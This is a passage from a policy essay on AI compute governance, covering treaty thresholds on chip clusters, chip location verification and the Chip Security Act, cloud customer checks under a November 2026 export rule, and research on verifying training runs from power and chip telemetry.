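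At the speed in the table, 16 chips running for a year would do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the prohibited amount. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, this fivefold margin lasts about 18 months, after which an unmonitored cluster could achieve in a year what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. The limit gives less protection at the lower threshold, since 16 chips can reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days.

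Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and setting them too high could be disastrous. They say the coalition should look for old chips as well as track new ones, even though new chips will soon greatly outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total. If governments had been monitoring 99% of the world's AI compute in January, the other 1% would have been 150,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in two days if someone could link them.

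Voluntary registration would not be enough for them either. Some owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. An honest government would struggle to disprove this, especially if it had chips on military bases that it did not want foreigners to enter.

This agreement is also the source of the restrictions on AI research that Barnett analysed, and of the tracking of researchers to enforce them. Scher and colleagues present the restrictions partly as a way to limit surveillance. Without them, they argue, the smallest dangerous cluster would shrink to a third of its size each year until ordinary home computers became dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and consider it morally undesirable to try. On their view, governments must choose between monitoring thousands or tens of thousands of researchers now and having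 reason to monitor everyone later.

### How governments could lose the option

Most governments are nowhere near agreeing to such a treaty, as its proponents admit. Barnett, who also worked on the draft, makes the more modest case that governments should act now to keep the option of restraining AI later. His paper describes several kinds of event that could remove this option, some much harder to reverse than others.

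| What goes wrong | Example | Could a government reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread beyond anyone's ability to track them | Smugglers sell them without records, or states stockpile them in case of a future ban | With difficulty |
| Compute thresholds stop working | Researchers publish much more efficient training methods | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Its developer cannot prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
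| Societies come to depend on AI | Voters and industries oppose any restraint | With difficulty |
| States refuse inspections | A government keeps foreigners out of its military data centres | Yes, if its leaders change their minds |

A government that begins tracking chips only after it becomes alarmed will not know where the earlier ones went. This argument resembles the National Research Council's finding on bulk collection and the past. Barnett recommends steps short of a ban. Governments could identify stockpiles, keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and discourage direct sales to small buyers, who would rent chips from cloud companies instead.

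He expects these steps to impose relatively little burden, which is probably right for identifying stockpiles. Discouraging direct sales would burden small buyers more, because a laboratory that rents its chips has to trust the cloud company with its data and pay whatever it charges. The proposal would let an outsider learn more about many people who are not targets, in case a government someday needs to find a few who are.

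The argument could also justify ever lower limits. Barnett says there are no clear signs of when chips have spread too far, and so recommends acting early. But a government could use the same uncertainty to defend a limit of 16 chips, or four, or one. Someone who accepts the argument still needs evidence of how much each further reduction would lower the risk. The time calculation provides some of that evidence, since it shows that training on clusters of 16 chips poses almost no danger at today's efficiency.

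It shows this only for training. A cluster of 16 chips is enough to run many finished models, so if a dangerous model already existed, the low limit would also help cover clusters that could run it.

### Training across several sites

The time calculation treats each cluster separately, but several clusters can work on a single run. Chips in an ordinary cluster constantly exchange the corrections they make to the model, which requires very fast connections. In distributed training, groups of chips in different places work on the same model and exchange information less often, over slower connections. Companies have an innocent reason to train this way, which is to avoid needing too much power at one site. Pilz and colleagues project that on current trends the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 would need nine gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, and suggest that companies may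 spread their runs over several sites as a result.

Distributed training makes the size of the largest cluster less important to a monitor than it would otherwise be, and the total number of unmonitored chips more important. A limit on cluster size works only if people cannot combine clusters that fall below it. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so governments might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. For the same reason, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres.

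Restrictions on training would change where it happens. Without them, developers will probably keep doing large runs in a few large data centres because that is easier. Under a ban, violators would have a reason to spread the work out. The current locations of AI compute are therefore good evidence of where a company will train its next model, but much weaker evidence of where a state would hide a prohibited one.

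How serious this is depends on who the monitor is worried about. Scher and Thiergart assume that the violator is a government with plenty of money and experts. A small group would find it much harder to acquire thousands of chips in several places and make them work together without anyone noticing. However, Barnett notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods, and cites a project that trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

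He lists several possible responses. A government could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or reduce their permitted size, though a lower size limit would make tracking harder and more intrusive. It could also ask intelligence agencies to look for hidden runs, or internet service providers to look for data transfers that suggest distributed training, although a competent violator might disguise the transfers.

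Using internet providers would greatly expand the monitoring. They would have to examine the traffic of many customers, most of whom have never owned an AI chip, to find the few who were training a model together. The National Research Council would call this targeted collection if the providers kept only the suspicious transfers and most of those came from prohibited training runs. Critics who object to automated filtering of everyone's messages would object to this too. It would also lose one advantage of monitoring compute, which is that a government can count chips without intercepting anyone's communications.

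### Concentrated power

Concentrating compute makes it easier to control as well as to monitor. If all large clusters are in a few monitored facilities, whoever runs those facilities can decide who trains a model and on what terms. A government could refuse a permit to a developer it disliked, and a developer barred from owning as many as 17 chips could not legally continue elsewhere.

The firms that own the facilities would gain power too. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all rent chips to other companies, and Google and Microsoft also develop their own models. A policy that pushed small buyers towards the cloud would increase the five largest owners' 71% share and make many start-ups dependent on their competitors. A regulator that relied on so few firms for information might also hesitate to confront them.

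The draft treaty's most powerful body would be an Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Each would have a strong interest in catching the other breaking the rules, but much less interest in protecting the other's citizens, or anyone else's, from misuse of the monitoring.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse central facilities, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. Their main reply is that doing nothing carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence, with little public oversight. The treaty would prevent this and give societies time to create institutions to govern such a system. To reduce the remaining danger, they suggest multilateral control, narrow legal powers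 and transparency.

Barnett and colleagues concede that measures of this kind would significantly expand international governmental authority over AI, but argue that governments would need much more invasive ones if they waited until dangerous systems were in use. That is plausible, since many more people run models than train large ones.

The comparison with doing nothing is persuasive to anyone who thinks superintelligence is likely soon. Someone who thinks it is decades away, or that many companies would reach it at about the same time, has less reason to fear rule by ten people and more reason to fear the new institutions. The treaty could last for decades, and officials who had controlled the world's compute for that long might be slow to agree that the danger had passed. Its proponents suggest conditions for ending it, including a years-long record of solving AI safety problems, but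 someone would have to judge whether the world had met them.

Moving chips into central facilities also creates a temptation to abandon the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that did so might be able to build a superintelligence quickly, because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories would make that take a decade or more, but people would lose the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues consider the risk acceptable if governments are willing to enforce the agreement. There is a similar risk to civil liberties, because a state could later seize a facility that it now only inspects.

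They also defend the agreement by pointing out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and controls exports. These examples show that such measures are feasible, but that surveillance included the phone-records programme, which intruded on nearly everyone for almost no benefit. The safeguards they suggest are also vaguer than those the European court required in *Big Brother Watch*.

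Much of this worry applies to forcing compute to concentrate, and less to monitoring the concentration that already exists. A government could register large clusters and leave them with their owners, who could still move their work to another provider or buy more chips. If it wanted to know only who could cross the European threshold within a year, it could ignore every separate cluster below about 800 H100-equivalents. It would have to lower that number as training became more efficient, and it would still miss anyone who combined several small clusters.

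## Knowing where chips are and who rents them

A register of large clusters goes out of date when someone moves the chips, and it leaves out owners who lie. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. Together, those chips would equal one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

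The second premise of the argument for narrow monitoring requires that a monitor can find the compute needed for dangerous models. The monitor has to check the location of resold or hidden chips remotely, and for rented chips it also has to learn who the customer is.

### How location verification works

A chip could report its own position, as a phone does, or a server could infer the position from the chip's place in the network. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) calls these methods asset-reported and topology-based. An owner can defeat them fairly easily by feeding the chip a false position or sending its traffic through another country. Delay-based verification is harder to fool because it measures how long the chip takes to answer a message, or "ping".

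Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. With a server in Singapore, the check might work like this:

1. The server, whose own location the monitor knows and trusts, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The signature proves which chip answered, and the random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer.
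3. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.
4. The server converts this time into a maximum distance. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so for a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

greatest distance = 200 km per ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 20 milliseconds to reply by fibre. Radio signals travel about one and a half times as fast, but a chip replying within 10 milliseconds would still have to be within 1,500 km, which rules out Hainan.

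The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables bend and busy networks add delay. An owner can make a chip look farther away by slowing its reply, but can't make it look closer, because nothing travels faster than light. A proxy server in Malaysia would not help a smuggler, because it would have to forward the number to the real chip and wait for the signature. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could put it in another device near the server that sent the number, but would have to do this for every chip.

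According to Transformer, companies already use the technology commercially, and developers have demonstrated it for AI security on Nvidia's H100 chips.

### What a reply cannot show

A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. If the chip takes 30 milliseconds to reply, it could be anywhere within 3,000 km of the server, whether in Hainan or in Malaysia on a congested line. More servers in more places would reduce this problem but not remove it.

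A chip without power can't reply, so the monitor can't tell whether it is in a warehouse, being smuggled or awaiting repair. Some data centres also stay off the internet for security, so someone has to check their chips in person.

The reply also does not show who is using the chip or what they are computing. A chip in Johor could pass every test while a firm in Beijing rents it. Finding a diverted chip does not get it back, either. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that the bill now before Congress would let the government locate chips but not switch them off.

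### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of checking the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by companies, and pings as three options.

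Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the department a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. If a check could not confirm that a chip had not been diverted, companies would have a reasonable time for repairs before they had to report it. Rehman, who wants a stricter law, objects to the bill's call for "periodic" inspections, arguing that only surprise visits would stop owners from moving chips out beforehand.

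The Senate included the bill and two others on chips in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed in early December to attach all three to the final defence package. Congress had not yet voted on the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

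People have disagreed about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. Newsroom America notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

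Nvidia largely ended the argument about feasibility on 30 November. It announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia was under heavy pressure at the time. US authorities were investigating one of its customers, Megaspeed of Singapore, over alleged smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export rules, according to Infobae.

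Fleet Intelligence locates chips by combining data from the servers with their communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It has no GPS receiver or remote off switch. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes a small program on the customer's servers that sends basic operating data to a platform run by Nvidia. The customer can use the results to show government auditors where its chips are.

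The software covers over 100,000 chips so far, about a quarter of the number that smugglers reportedly took to China in two years. Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company has not announced any penalties for customers who refuse to comply. The programme shows that location checks work on chips whose owners cooperate, but not yet that they work against owners who are competent at cheating.

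### Tracking every chip to find the diverted ones

Chip tracking is a good test of whether monitoring can be confined to specific threats. The system has to cover every chip because nobody knows in advance which ones smugglers will divert. Whether this is targeted or bulk collection depends on what data the government keeps.

Suppose the system tracks 3 million chips abroad. Diverted chips never confirm their location, and 1% of the others also fail to because of faults, repairs or slow networks. The table shows the share of the government's records that would be about chips that nobody had diverted. All the figures are invented.

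| What the government keeps | If smugglers divert 100,000 chips | If smugglers divert 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| The location of every chip | 97% | Over 99% |
| Only reports of failed checks | 29,000 of 129,000, or 22% | 29,900 of 39,900, or 75% |

A record of every chip is bulk collection by the National Research Council's measure, whether smuggling is common or rare. Reports of failed checks are fairly targeted when smuggling is common, but the same reporting rule becomes bulk collection if smuggling falls by nine-tenths. Tracking might cause that fall by deterring smugglers. A high share of false alarms could therefore mean that the system was working, and an official who judged it only by that share might cancel it by mistake.

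Rehman notes that the Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this to be compulsory, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty on AI. Verifying a treaty may be a good use of the records, but it isn't the use Congress is debating, and it is an example of the function creep that worries Miller.

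The tracking covers many chips but far fewer people. Data centres buy these chips by the thousand, so 3 million of them might belong to only a few thousand firms. The phone-records programme, by contrast, covered a large part of the American population.

This monitoring is also shallow, at least on paper. A ping reveals a chip's location, which is the first level of access, and a record of end users adds the second. Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia introduced in 2025 to help customers monitor their chips' performance, could go deeper. Performance data can show how hard the chips are working, which is close to the third level, volume. A government that wanted only locations would do better to require only the ping, or to have the software delete all other data before it leaves the customer's servers.

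A narrower option is to track only the chips of buyers who accept tracking in return for some benefit. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a Commerce Department scheme that gives certain foreign data centres easier access to chips if they can verify that the chips have stayed in the country. This gives honest buyers a reason to join, but the department would still need another way to find smugglers, who have no reason to take part.

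The Chip Security Act has large gaps as a way of finding compute in general. It would not cover Huawei's chips or chips inside the United States, which had about three-quarters of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' sample. It would cover chips already abroad only if someone re-exports them or transfers them within a country. A smuggled chip can stay offline, but investigators would know which chip was missing because it did not respond, and they would know from sales records who had bought it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who says the government has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

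### Hoefer's objections

*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025), written soon after the Chip Security Act was introduced, argues that the bill is unworkable, dangerous and unfair to honest companies. Hoefer works for Monument Advocacy, a Washington lobbying firm.

Real-time location tracking looks more workable now than when Hoefer wrote that it was not feasible at scale and that owners could send pings through proxies or disable them. Nvidia now requires many customers to install tracking software, and a proxy adds to the delay that the server measures. Owners can still disable the pings, but supporters reply that this matters less for large operations. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than ones built into the hardware, but points out that a big data centre would have to fake the locations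 of many thousands of chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found pings more cost-effective than physical inspections and recommends combining them with a small number of inspections. A few surprise visits would especially help with chips that don't respond to pings.

Hoefer's security objection has held up better. He warns that attackers could exploit tracking features and that the system could reveal sensitive locations. Satellites can already find the largest sites, but a list of smaller ones would be new and valuable to a spy. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) raises a similar concern in its subtitle, "Building an Attack Surface", and argues that attaching the bill to the defence package has inhibited debate.

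CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety lobbying group, replies that the text explicitly forbids kill switches. The passage it quotes says only that nothing in the bill should be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a block on use outside a set area). A chipmaker could still add one, and a later law could require one. According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose next year that advanced chips must verify a licence before they connect. The group's better reply is that companies, rather than the government, would prove where their chips are, so the government would not need a central list of locations that someone could steal. The Commerce Department would still have the option to keep one.

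Hoefer also thinks that honest firms would bear most of the burden while smugglers carried on. The direct financial cost looks small, since Fleet Intelligence is free, but a firm whose chips often failed the check could spend a lot of time explaining the failures. How much time would depend on the error rate and on how long the department allowed for repairs.

His strongest point is that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or help train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. He would rather have governments watch who acquires chips, how they use them and whether they pose a risk. This would catch people whom location checks miss, but it requires deeper monitoring than a ping, with at least the second level of access and probably the third or fourth.

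### Checking who the customer is

A Chinese company that can't buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that chips rented abroad supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. Location checks alone could miss these rentals, because every chip could be where its owner says it is.

Know-your-customer checks are the usual remedy. Before renting out chips, a cloud company asks for the customer's name, address and owners, compares them with official documents, and checks whether the customer is on any list of restricted firms. It may repeat the check if the customer's use grows. The company can refuse or report a suspicious customer.

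In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed making this part of a larger role for cloud companies, which would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers were doing and enforce the rules. Such a scheme can be narrow if the companies closely check only their largest customers.

The Commerce Department's January 2024 draft rule was much broader. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small the account, and to report those who trained large AI models with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Companies would have had to check their American customers too, to find out which customers were foreign. The identity checks came from a 2021 order by President Trump aimed at foreign hackers. They had to cover small accounts because a hacker could rent an ordinary server for a few dollars. Most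 of the checks would have been unnecessary for monitoring large training runs.

The department did not finalise the rule before President Biden left office, and the duty to report training runs lost its basis when Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI.

### The November 2026 rule

In November 2026 the department sought similar information through export controls. BIS (2026), the bureau that runs those controls, said its new rule would stop companies from getting around them by using data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027.

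The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception, subject to reporting, for American-owned buyers. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the four Asian countries were among the eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. The rule also requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies based in China, Russia and about 20 other places, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence.

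The threshold equals about 750 H100 chips, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed used in the earlier calculations, that many chips would take about 386 days to do 10²⁵ FLOP, the upper European threshold. So the rule does not cover most customers who could not train a large model within a year.

To enforce restrictions on remote access, a chip supplier has to know its customer's customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the Bureau of Industry and Security expects suppliers to keep records of a data centre's own checks, including whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own any of its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead. Companies that only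 house other firms' servers may also have to ask questions, because they can be liable for restricted users who come in through tenants or subtenants (Mondaq, 2026).

How many customers this affects depends on whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all restricted customers together. National Law Review describes it as applying to compute for "a company", whereas Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says "companies" and calls the method of adding up compute a key issue for comment. If each customer counts separately, a data centre needs to look closely only at those renting about 750 chips or more. If all restricted customers count together, a hundred of them renting eight chips each would exceed the threshold, and the data centre would have to investigate the ownership of nearly every customer.

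The rule selects customers mainly by where their parent company is based, which is a poor guide to whether they are building something dangerous. A Chinese logistics firm could need a licence, while a reckless developer in Europe would not. An exemption for systems that recommend products and posts removes some harmless uses. ChinaTalk discusses whether the rule, which does not apply inside the US, could move Chinese customers from Malaysia to data centres near Washington. These faults matter less in a rule meant to slow China's AI industry than they would in one meant to find dangerous models.

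### The Remote Access Security Act

It is unclear whether the Commerce Department has the legal power to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to say that export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The bureau's past support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that The Standard says would give the department authority over such rentals, also suggests that the department lacked that authority. However, National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the department now says the practice has been illegal since 2023.

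The Remote Access Security Act was not among the three bills cleared for the defence package in December. But one of those three, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions against Chinese firms using chips in foreign data centres, according to Eastland, so Congress may settle at least part of the question through that bill. Nvidia has said it supports legislation to authorise the new restrictions.

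More legal authority would do little to help a government detect front companies. A customer can have genuine documents and a local director while taking instructions from someone else. It can also rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated cloud companies, none of which would have reason to think it was a large customer. A government would have to combine the companies' records to notice, and it would need records on many customers it had no reason to watch in order to find the ones it did not already suspect.

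## Telling what a computation is without reading its contents

Even a perfect register of chips and customers would not show what the chips are computing. A firm that rents 2,000 chips might be forecasting the weather, answering users' questions or training a model that can help design pathogens. The third premise of the argument for narrow monitoring is that a monitor can tell these uses apart without reading anyone's files.

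The premise covers four questions, and each generally takes more access to answer than the one before.

| Question | What the monitor needs | Level of access |
|---|---|---|
| How much was computed? | Usage logs, or a power meter | 3 (volume) |
| Was it training or inference? | Readings of power, traffic or chip activity over time | 4 (type of work) |
| Was it the work the operator declared? | The declaration, plus recordings of the declared work or the files to repeat it | 4 or 5 |
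| Was it dangerous? | The model itself, to test, or a record of what it did | 5 (contents) |

### How much was computed

An honest data centre can answer the first question from its own records. Scher and Thiergart describe a fuller version called compute accounting. The data centre logs what its chips did, inspectors check the log, and the operator then shows that the unchecked chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, and inspectors confirm all but 300,000 of the 7.2 million chip-hours in a month. The remainder could hide at most:

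300,000 × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP

That is far below the upper European threshold of 10²⁵, though an operator who hid that amount every month would reach the threshold in just under two years.

An operator can falsify a log, but every operation uses energy, so a power meter on the supply cable offers an independent check. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a meter could miss on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. The difficulty is that the energy per operation is not fixed. It varied by a factor of about 25, mostly because arithmetic on long, precise numbers costs more than arithmetic on short ones. Even with 16-bit numbers alone, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An operator could do the declared work cheaply, let the monitor assume it was expensive, and use the spare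 energy for something else:

hidden operations = (declared operations × gap in energy per operation + uncertainty about idle energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

In the worst case, the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second. The gap of 1.09 picojoules per operation leaves about 143 watts unexplained, and uncertainty about idle power adds another 41 watts. The total of 184 watts is enough for 361 trillion hidden operations a second at 0.51 picojoules each. That is 1.16 times the chip's capacity for 16-bit work, which is possible if the hidden operations use shorter numbers, because the chip handles those twice as fast.

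This bound is pessimistic, since it assumes every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. But a schedule that Kimpson and colleagues constructed still hid at least 0.41 of capacity. With much more access, including the ability to repeat the declared work under known conditions, the figure falls to 0.059. If the same fraction applied to a site with 100,000 H100 chips, the hidden part could still do 10²⁵ operations in about 20 days. So a monitor who distrusts the operator may need access to the declared work just to find out how much computing took place.

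### Training or inference

In each training step, a chip computes corrections to the model's weights, which inference skips, and then updates the weights, drawing less power during the update. In a large cluster the chips also pause to exchange corrections, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Workload classification means inferring the type of a computation from patterns like these. Researchers usually record many examples of each type and use a statistical program to find the differences.

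Three experiments tried to identify computations without reading their contents, using measurements at different distances from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) used the readings of power use, temperature and activity that Nvidia chips already record. Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) simulated a meter on the power supply to a whole data centre.

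| Signal | Test conditions | Undisguised work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters in the chip | 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, with up to eight chips at once | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% detected when the evader had studied the classifier and used a new disguise |
| Current to one chip | 930 five-second recordings on one H200, covering 17 models and 25 non-AI tasks | 97% classified correctly | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
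| Power to the whole site | Simulated five-minute recordings | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | As little as 27% detected in five minutes, but at least 87% of runs over a day |

These are good results for such a young field. Disguising training also slowed it by 28–69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. The best disguise against the simulated meter required 93–267% more compute to train a small model equally well. A state might pay for the extra compute, but a start-up probably could not.

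The accuracy figures may not hold under new conditions, though. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and tested them on new recordings from the same model of chip. One missed a hidden training run completely, and the other caught it but labelled all the processing of users' prompts as training. Differences in recording equipment may explain some of these errors, but a treaty inspector would face such differences too.

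Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also raised false alarms, flagging about 3% of the runs that were not training. At a site with 10,000 such runs, that rate would produce about 300 false alarms even if no customer were hiding anything. Their results assume that the operator cannot forge the counters, and ensuring this would require tamper-resistant hardware. An outside sensor avoids that problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

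Distinguishing training from inference might become less useful, even with a perfect classifier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as inference becomes more capable and the two come to look more alike.

### Whether the work matches the declaration

If an operator must declare all its work, a monitor can look for anything undeclared instead of having to recognise every kind of prohibited work. Kimpson tested this on one Nvidia H200 running a small model of 168 million parameters. The detection program learned only from recordings of permitted work, which was processing prompts, generating answers and idling. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. In a continuous test it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, half of them within about three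 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but if every chip produced one false alarm per 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 a day.

An alarm means that the chip did something undeclared, which need not be training. Harmless non-AI work kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time. The check can also fail unnoticed if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the permitted work, because the program will then classify training as normal. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one type of disguised run. Kimpson compares this to the verification of nuclear warheads, where inspectors must confirm that their reference warhead is real.

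A developer with its own cluster can reasonably declare everything it runs. In a cloud data centre with 500 customers, all 500 would have to declare their work in advance so that a monitor could notice the few who were hiding something. This reduces the need to monitor suspects deeply, but only by monitoring everyone else more intrusively.

A current reading also cannot show which model the chips trained, or on what data. The best-known proposal for checking that is Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Scher and Thiergart credit it for the idea of repeating parts of a declared run in a data centre that both sides trust. *SciCheck* (2026) gives a recent version:

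1. The developer divides the run into short segments and saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at the start and end of each.
2. At intervals, the developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the checkpoints, which would no longer match if anyone altered them.
3. A random draw then selects the segments to check. The developer cannot know the result in advance, so it cannot prepare only those segments.
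4. The verifier loads a segment's first checkpoint, repeats the training steps on the declared data, and compares the result with the saved one.

Honest results differ slightly because of rounding. A segment that the developer never computed, or trained on other data, differs much more. If a share *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *k* of them:

chance of finding a false segment = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

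If 5% of the segments are false, checking 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a run of 10,000 segments, that means repeating only 0.6% of the work.

The developer might still find a way to fake a passing segment with little compute. An appendix to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests further tests, such as whether the checkpoints improve at the rate researchers expect from the compute used. The check also shows only that the declared run happened. The same chips could have done a secret run while otherwise idle, so a monitor also needs compute accounting.

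Repeating a run requires the code, data and weights, the deepest level of access. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose putting these into a small cluster that both sides secure. The monitor would supply and protect the chips, and the operator would control what information left the room, which might be only "pass" or "fail". Inspectors would not read the files, but a machine under their control would process all of them. Cryptographic proofs might remove the need to hand anything over, but *OVIG* (2026), which proposes another method based on repeating parts of a run, notes that these proofs still take a lot of computation and are hard to use for large models.

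### Whether the model is dangerous

Testers have to run a model to find out what it can do, and secure hardware might let them do this without seeing the weights. In a technique called confidential computing, the developer and the testers each encrypt their material and give access only to a program that both have inspected. The chip runs the program and signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues.

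Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software. That software could record each job and sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. The monitor would then learn one agreed fact, such as that no training run had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough. They cite an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the security features of Intel and AMD chips. Flaws in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

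An alternative is to attach a separate secure processor to each chip, an idea known as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. About a year and a half later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed the broader framework at an early design stage.

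### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into a plan for verifying international rules on AI. It covers only computing that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. They divide the problem into checking the uses that operators declare and searching for uses that they do not. Each half has two parts:

- Declared uses: confirm that the operator did the work it claims, then confirm that the work obeyed the rules, for instance by testing the model.
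- Undeclared uses: confirm that known clusters did nothing else on a large scale, then confirm that there are no large hidden clusters.

If all four hold, no large violation can have taken place, except one made up of many small violations. The plan is about as strong as its weakest part, because a sensible cheater will target it. A monitor with a 99% chance of catching a violation in three of the parts and a 40% chance in the fourth has roughly a 40% chance overall.

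Baker and colleagues therefore propose six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four parts by itself.

| Layer | What it could offer | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of code, data and results | Early versions exist, but attackers can probably break them |
| Taps on the network between chips | Signs of traffic that does not fit the declared work | Needs suitable devices and ways to analyse the traffic |
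| Physical sensors, with repeated segments | An independent check on power use and declared runs | Tests on single chips and simulations; needs trusted clusters |
| Whistleblowers | Reports of secret work | Usable fairly soon, but depends on someone talking |
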